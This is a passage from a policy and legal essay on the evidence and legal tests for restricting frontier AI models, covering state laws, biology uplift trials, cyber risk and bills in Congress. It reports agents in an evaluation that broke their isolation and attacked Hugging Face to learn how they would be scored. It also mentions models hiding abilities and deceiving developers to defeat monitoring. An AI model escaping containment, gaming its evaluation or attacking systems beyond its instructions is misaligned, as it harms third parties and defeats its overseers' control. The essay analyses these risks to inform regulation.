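The incident reporting rules have a narrower gap that seems harder to justify. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model could help make a biological weapon, its developer would not have to report the theft of its weights under that category until the theft led to death or injury. Only one category clearly covers a warning sign before any injury. It applies only when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test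 designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Business groups criticized the revenue test because small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size for the same reason. California's legislators accepted part of this criticism, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then require new legislation. The test spares small companies some expense, but it also exempts a company with $400 million in revenue, which could surely afford to publish a risk assessment.

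By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the casualty and damage figures could stay in place without anyone having to justify them. The agencies that administer the New York and Illinois laws may recommend changes to any part of them, but New York's first report is not due until 2028, and Illinois's is not due until January 2029.

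## Would the present evidence on frontier AI meet these tests?

The present evidence would probably support a finding that frontier AI models may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public, but it would be much less likely to meet the stricter Benzene standard. The state AI laws do not require either finding. Suppose, though, that Congress copied both tests into a statute on frontier models and told an agency to apply them to what researchers and companies have published.

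### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. The models ran without classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

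Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
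| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but neither difference in success rates was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered success slightly, made no difference or helped substantially.

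Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Skeptics can point out that about 95% of the AI group failed even with unfiltered models and a fully equipped laboratory. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is manual skill, which biologists learn from mentors and repeated failure. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which fits her account.

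People who are more worried can point to the quality of the advice. SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' transcripts, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

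If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models may not help them much, but if bad advice was the cause, the result could change quickly as models improve. The trial used models from mid-2025, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still cited it for the effect on novices' laboratory work.

### Screen tests, trained scientists and would-be attackers

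AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, notes that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong.

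The people in that study also got less out of the models than the models could provide. Hindustan Times reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. A user who copied the model's answers would have done better. But in the laboratory, someone still has to carry out the answer, and the trial suggests that on-screen tests alone are a poor guide to how well novices will do that.

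Neither study tested trained scientists, who may get more from AI because they can recognize a wrong answer. Much of the public evidence about them comes from developers. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, assumes the model can help people make known biological or chemical weapons, a level the company calls CB-1. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

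The number of people who would try to make such a weapon is even less certain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that people who want to kill rarely have the necessary expertise. But University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

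Anthropic has also described five cases since December 2025 in which people used its models for research that could support biological weapons. One involved research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. ABC Audio's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone meant harm. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes another case, a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The work could have helped vaccine research, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. These cases show that people ask for this kind of help, but the number of cases does not measure the number of attempted attacks.

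A larger trial with current models would fill the first gap. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before. A researcher who worked on the first trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and suggests running such trials every six months (METR, 2026). Studies of whether AI helps expert teams would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at designing something new is difficult to define. No trial can show how many people will attempt an attack, so an agency would also need intelligence reports and developers' records of the accounts they block.

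### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks includes a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Irish Times. This breach is stronger evidence than a test score because the models had to get past a working company's defenses, which had not been built for a test.

Developers' tests also show growing ability. Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about AI and hacking earlier in the year. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds a later version, Mythos 5.1, on every cyber evaluation it reports. The company sees no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive methods. But when it tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

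The present evidence lacks a measure of the damage. A skeptic can say that criminals had effective tools before AI, that defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, and that breaking into one company is very different from shutting down a city's hospitals. Others can answer that AI makes skilled labor cheap, so an attack that once needed a team may soon need only one person. Murray and colleagues try to fill this gap with risk models, but the models rest largely on expert judgment.

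Better records of how often cyberattacks occur and what they cost would help most. Companies already report many attacks, and they could add each attack's cost and any evidence that AI was used. Researchers could also measure how much AI contributes to the success of attacks by randomly assigning skilled testers to attack realistic practice networks with or without AI while defenders try to stop them.

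### Agents that exceed their instructions

The Hugging Face attack is also the clearest evidence for the third hazard, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an OpenAI cyber evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would be scored.

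That motive supports a less alarming interpretation, since the agents were pursuing a narrow goal in a badly contained test and the obvious remedy is better containment. But agents can cause damage without a hostile goal, and the isolation that was supposed to stop these agents failed. Even so, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. Agents have exceeded their authority, but it is still unclear how often that could end in a catastrophe.

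Developers have published arguments about this probability but few numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior, meaning that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely". Four supporting arguments, including one from experience with earlier models, each justify only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they depend on separate evidence. But several of them could fail at once if a model can tell when it is being tested, and Anthropic lists greater awareness of testing among the limitations.

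An agency would want to know how often AI agents exceed their authority per million runs, and how serious the results are. Developers could report every such event, including harmless ones, along with the total number of runs. Even 10,000 monitored runs without a serious breach would be consistent with a rate of 300 serious breaches per million runs. Independent teams could also test whether agents can escape the systems meant to contain them.

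### How good are the experts' estimates?

Experts disagree widely about these dangers, and they usually express their views in words rather than numbers. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he expected a moment of alarm over AI and biology, and potentially another major hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". Olvera, by contrast, thinks the need for manual skill limits what AI can contribute for now.

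The biology trial gave researchers a rare chance to compare forecasts with a result. Biologists and skilled forecasters had expected AI to raise the completion rate for the core tasks from 12% to 27%. AI did not raise the rate, and METR says several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat in response.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would finish, including in the group without AI. They may have been less wrong about AI's effect. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% range for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). An agency that relied on expert opinion should therefore ask separately how difficult an attack is and how much AI helps, because an expert can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

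### Evidence from the companies under review

Developers run many of the tests, write the thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators do not let food and drug makers be the only judges of their products' safety. It cites Google, which announced in 2025 that a Gemini model had crossed its early warning level for cyberattacks. Google alone had chosen that level and decided how to respond.

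A company can also change its threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 level used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet than the old one.

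Safeguards may also fail to operate as described. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

An agency could reasonably give a company's admission that its filters failed more weight than its reassurances, because the company has little reason to invent such a failure. It is less clear how much weight to give a company's claims that its model has dangerous abilities, since those claims also advertise how powerful the model is.

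Outside research is not always fully independent either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so companies could provide two-thirds of its funding. These arrangements do not make the research wrong, but an agency relying on it would need the underlying data so critics could check the results.

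### Added risk and total risk

Many assessments measure only a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline, so the result depends on the baseline. The biology trial used people with internet access, a sensible baseline for measuring what AI contributes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

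This has some logic, because strict safeguards on one model may achieve little if an attacker can use another. But as Williams and colleagues observe, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Small increases also accumulate. If each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

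An error in an early assessment can also carry over to later ones. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" partly because it had given an earlier model, Fable 5, the same rating and found nothing newly concerning. Two months later, its overall assessment for Opus 5.5 was "low". Anthropic gave no probability for either rating, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference is.

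Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse because their developers cannot recall them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, and presents this as the best rate among comparable open-weight models. About one harmful request in nine still gets through, and users may be able to remove the safeguards altogether. Once a model like this is part of the baseline, every later model appears to add less danger.

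The legal tests differ in how they treat the argument that attackers could switch to a competitor's model. Under Judge Wright's reasoning in the leaded gasoline case, a developer could not defeat an endangerment finding just by pointing to its competitors. Under the Benzene decision, an agency must also show that its rule would reduce a significant risk. A rule for one company might fail that test if attackers could switch models, so the agency would do better to regulate all developers together.

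### Applying the four tests

The table gives the likely result for each hazard, assuming the agency writes a careful explanation and a court reviews it in the usual way.

| Test | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Agents exceeding instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significant risk is more likely than not | Probably not met | Arguable for financial damage, probably not for mass deaths | Probably not met |
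| May reasonably be anticipated to endanger | Probably met | Met | Probably met |
| More than de minimis | Met | Met | Met |
| Worth the cost | Probably for filters, unclear for delaying a release | Probably for limits on the most dangerous uses | Probably for better containment, unclear for a halt to training |

To meet the first test, an agency has to show that a *significant* risk is more likely than not. The biology trial's pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least slightly with a typical task. An agency could mistake this for meeting the test, but slight help to a novice who would almost certainly fail anyway may not create a significant risk.

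The size of the risk also depends on the chance of an attack without AI, which the trial could not measure. Suppose that without AI there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million Americans, and that AI multiplies this chance by 1.42. AI then adds 420 expected deaths a year, which raises each American's risk of death over 45 years by about 1 in 18,000. That is far below OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, but about nine times the six in a million that OSHA once suggested might be enough to count as significant. If the yearly chance without AI is only one in a million, the added risk over 45 years falls to about 0.6 in a million, which most agencies would call trivial.

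Companies' precautionary statements do not solve this problem. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. OSHA lost the Benzene case after making a similar argument. An agency could instead follow Justice Powell and rely on expert opinion. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, which would make this approach harder but would not rule it out, because even the Benzene plurality accepted cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientists supported them.

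Cyberattacks have the best chance of passing the first test, if the statute counts financial damage. An agency could use the Hugging Face breach, test results and records of past losses to estimate the risk from ordinary attacks. It could not yet estimate the risk of an attack that kills thousands of people.

The endangerment test is easier to meet because preliminary evidence can be enough. An agency could cite the large gains on tests done on a screen, the developers' own precautions and the July attack. Judge Wilkey, who dissented in the leaded gasoline case, would probably have objected that the evidence left out steps between a chatbot's answer and an epidemic. That objection is strongest for biology, where the one large laboratory trial found no significant effect. The agency's best answer is that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and that it tested models that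 developers have since replaced.

The same gaps in the evidence would also weaken an agency's case for calling any of these hazards de minimis. The upper end of the trial's range, 2.62, is too high for that, and nobody has a reliable rate for serious breaches by agents. The result of the third test therefore depends more on who bears the burden of proof than on how dangerous the models are.

Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends on what it requires. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic would cost $10 trillion, and filters costing $100 million a year would remove 90% of the risk AI adds. If AI multiplies the chance of an attack by 1.42, the filters break even when the yearly chance of an attack without AI is at least 1 in 38,000. Delaying a model for a year would break even only if that chance is at least 1 in 1,900, assuming the delay costs $2 billion and reduces the risk by the same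 amount.

If a second trial cost the same as the first, it would cost about a thousandth as much as that delay, so an unsure regulator could reasonably pay for the trial before ordering the delay. This works only if the developer can withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once it is released, so the regulator would need the trial's result before then.

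## Who could set a threshold for AI, and how might it be written?

Congress would probably have to write any national threshold for restricting frontier AI, because no existing statute clearly lets a federal agency block a model on safety grounds. States can act on their own, as three have, but Congress can override them. By December 2026, members of Congress were considering several competing proposals that differ considerably in what the government would have to find before it could stop a model.

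### Why an old statute probably won't do

The Supreme Court first relied on the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit pollution from existing power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had usually taken this to mean equipment or practices that made each plant cleaner. In 2015 it set limits so low that power companies would have had to shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that EPA needed clear authorization from Congress for a decision of that size. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems nobody foresaw.

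Frontier AI is a good example of such a problem, but Kagan's view lost. If the Federal Trade Commission tried to block a model under its power over "unfair" business practices, it would be using a general word in an old statute to control a very large industry, much as EPA did.

*Loper Bright* (2024) makes the wording of a new statute more important, because judges now settle any ambiguity themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by authorizing it to define a term, and judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits. If Congress copied the states' phrase "foreseeable and material risk" without defining "material", a judge would decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten million deaths is material. Congress could give that decision to an agency with technical staff by adding a sentence that authorizes the agency to define the term.

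The executive branch has already acted without a new law. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June and forced the company to remove them from public access. The think tank calls this de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. A developer could challenge such an order under the major questions doctrine, though judges often give presidents more latitude on national security. The developer might also decide that suing the government would hurt it more than complying.

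### Would a risk finding help the law survive?

Justices Stevens and Rehnquist raised concerns about delegation in the Benzene case, which suggest that a broad AI law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required a finding of risk.

Current doctrine does not require Congress to set a threshold itself. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Whitman*, the 2001 air quality case, Justice Scalia wrote that Congress need not specify how much of a regulated harm is too much. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, the challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount the Federal Communications Commission could raise from phone companies. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan found enough guidance in the statute's description of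 the services and people the fund supports, and in the word "sufficient", which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

An AI statute could therefore probably survive without a numerical threshold. A law that let an official restrict models whenever she thought it wise would still invite a constitutional challenge, especially with three justices favoring stricter limits on delegation. Requiring her to find a stated kind of danger first would make the law easier to defend. Developers could then dispute that finding each time she restricted a model, so some litigation would shift from the statute to individual orders.

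### What the states can do

State legislatures have general authority to protect health and safety, so they do not need a grant of power from Congress. The federal major questions and nondelegation doctrines do not limit what they can enact, although state constitutions have their own rules on delegation. California, for example, could ban the release of dangerous models at any threshold it chose, subject to federal law and the Constitution's limits on burdening interstate commerce.

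Federal opposition is a more immediate problem. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that the president cannot cancel state laws by himself. He can still discourage them. In February the White House called a Utah bill on AI safety plans "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

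Congress could go further and override (preempt) state laws. The trade group CCIA wants one national standard and claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That division is sensible because a state agency has little access to intelligence about would-be attackers, and a model banned in Utah can still harm people there.

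States will keep shaping the rules in the meantime. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely copies the states', with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The July bill requires the harm to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier draft did not. The bill also closes two gaps in the state laws. It covers help in developing a "cyber weapon", even if a person directs the model throughout, and it treats any theft of model weights as a reportable incident, even if no one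 is hurt.

The bill contains two tests, one applied by an assessor and the other by the Commerce Secretary. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need outside assessments. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, a comparison the state laws don't require. But an unfavorable assessment leads to recommended corrections, and the Secretary can suspend a model only after determining that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before such a determination.

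The FRONTIER Act's standard of "imminent" catastrophic risk may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the disaster could be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between the two readings, and that choice could determine whether the government may act before an attacker has a plan.

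The bill changed after Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By December 4 it was one of three serious frontier AI bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

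The second is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the draft's emergency power as covering models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

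In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent part of the year negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell how much evidence the government would need to judge a model unsafe. Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Thune and Cruz will lose their majority in January. Maria Cantwell, who could then chair the Commerce Committee, wants auditors to confirm that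 developers meet federal safeguards before release.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above the usual casualty and damage figures. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an obvious interest in a narrow trigger, though review by a judge would also protect its competitors from a hostile administration.

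The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to outsiders. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

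| Proposal | What the government must find to stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order, unacceptable danger to block a release | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, since release requires approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
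| Senate talks | That the model is unsafe, with no published definition | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, near-term risk of the stated size and kind | A federal judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security Department |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then hold a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

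### One model, four triggers

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 60 days. It beats expert virologists on troubleshooting tests, but nobody has run a laboratory trial with it. The regulator's experts think the model, even with its safeguards, would add between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million Americans. That is between 1 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. Each American's added risk of death over 45 years would be between about 1 in 7.6 million and 1 in 7,600.

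Under a **significant-risk finding**, the regulator would probably lose, because even the most pessimistic estimate is less than a seventh of OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000. Congress could instead define significance by expected deaths. If it chose 100 a year, the regulator would have to show that the model more likely than not raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 1 in 100,000. Because the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the regulator might well fail to show this, and the developer could then release the model on schedule.

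An **endangerment trigger** would be much easier to meet. The regulator could cite the test scores and the upper estimates, and argue, as Judge Wright did about lead, that a smaller probability is enough when the harm is so large. But an ordinary rulemaking would take far longer than 60 days, so the statute would need to let the regulator act in the meantime. The same reasoning would apply to competitors' models with similar abilities. If the finding created an automatic duty, the regulator would have to act on all of them, which may be an advantage, since attackers can switch models.

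Congress could instead create a **presumption triggered by a capability threshold**. A model that beat expert virologists on named tests would be presumed too dangerous to release without specified protections. This resembles the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky proposed in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, under which a developer whose model has a certain ability must have certain protections ready or delay. The regulator would only have to prove the test result. The developer could rebut the presumption with a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it, or with evidence that its safeguards had withstood a month of attacks by outside testers.

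The drafters would have to decide how much evidence overcomes the presumption. In ordinary federal civil cases, a presumption requires the other side to produce some evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Under that rule, if this developer submitted one favorable expert report, the regulator would still have to prove the danger. To avoid this, the statute would have to place the burden of persuasion on the developer.

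A presumption also depends on well-chosen tests. A model might hide its abilities, or do well on a screening test without being any help in a laboratory. The regulator therefore needs the power to change the tests and to tighten or loosen the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

With **premarket approval**, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. This developer could not show that the chance of an epidemic is tiny, so the release would have to wait, even though the regulator could not show that the chance is large. A drug company can test its product on several thousand patients, but nobody can run a trial of an epidemic. An approval law would therefore need a standard that a developer can meet, such as safeguards that withstand a set amount of expert attack. It would then resemble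 the presumption, except that every covered model, including the harmless ones, would have to go through approval.

Approval at release would also miss dangers that arise during testing or internal use. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by requiring tests before a company deploys a model internally.

| Trigger | Who bears the burden? | Result for this model | Closest current proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
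| Significant-risk finding | Government | Probably released | Anthropic's draft |
| Endangerment trigger | Government, but preliminary evidence can be enough | Restricted, perhaps too late | FRONTIER Act, if "imminent" has its literal meaning |
| Presumption from a capability threshold | Developer, once the government proves the test result | Held until the developer rebuts the presumption or adds protections | SAFE AI Act's safety standards, loosely |
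| Premarket approval | Developer | Held until approved | MONITOR Act |

### Matching the restriction to the evidence

Congress does not have to choose a single trigger. It could let weak evidence support mild measures and require stronger evidence for severe ones:

| Evidence | What the government could require |
|---|---|
| Training compute above a set amount | Publication, incident reports and access for government testers |
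| A test result above a capability threshold | Stronger safeguards, limited access and an outside trial |
| A reasonable expectation of serious danger | A temporary halt |
| A significant risk that is more likely than not | A ban until the developer shows that the danger has passed |

The hypothetical model would meet the second condition immediately and probably the third. The regulator could delay the release for a few months, order a laboratory trial at the developer's expense and then decide with better evidence.

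The July FRONTIER Act already ties the evidence required to the length of a halt. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without the full finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take about four findings. This is a reasonable check on a regulator, though renewals could become a formality if the facts never change.

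A graded law can still fail if an agency collects information but never acts on it. Deadlines would help, as they did at OSHA, but Congress should also specify what happens if the agency misses one. If the agency does nothing, premarket approval blocks the model's release, while a significant-risk test allows it. For a model that has already crossed a capability threshold, a short automatic hold on its release seems the safer default.

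Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. For much of that time, the Secretary could halt models without the testing program meant to identify which ones to stop.

### Does a demanding threshold discipline regulators or paralyze them?

Requiring a regulator to prove a danger would make it harder to block a model because a rival lobbied against it or the president dislikes its maker. The Center for American Progress says the current federal process operates in near-total secrecy, which would be harder to maintain if regulators had to publish their findings. Under the July FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders.

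Critics of precaution add that delay can also hurt people. For example, a halted model might have found software flaws before criminals did. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because regulation creates its own risks, which the principle would also forbid. Adam Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*, would generally let people try new technologies and deal with the harms as they appear. This is good advice when harms are small and reversible, as most problems with new software are, but it is much weaker for a model that might help start an epidemic.

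Margot Kaminski, another law professor, questions the focus on risk itself. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that treating harms as risks to manage tends to assume that people will use the technology, and it neglects harms that are hard to quantify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. As with the Delaney Clause, officials would not have to measure risk, only decide whether something belongs to the banned category. That could be difficult, because the proposed definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", and current models already do so on many tasks.

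The main argument against a demanding threshold is that the evidence may arrive too late. Representative Sam Liccardo says Congress made the mistake of waiting for documented harm from social media (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Baker Botts observes that the AI incidents disclosed so far have not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but a regulator who had to wait for harm on that scale could act only after the kind of disaster the law was meant to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues, in the California report, accept that the extreme forecasts may be wrong but warn that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they are right.

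The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. According to the California report, tobacco companies held evidence of harm that the public could not see. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, its developer has little reason to pay for a trial that might supply the proof. A developer that has to prove safety has a strong reason to pay for a trial, but also a reason to design it to favor the model. Congress could address both problems by requiring an independent trial whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, however much evidence it requires for a ban.
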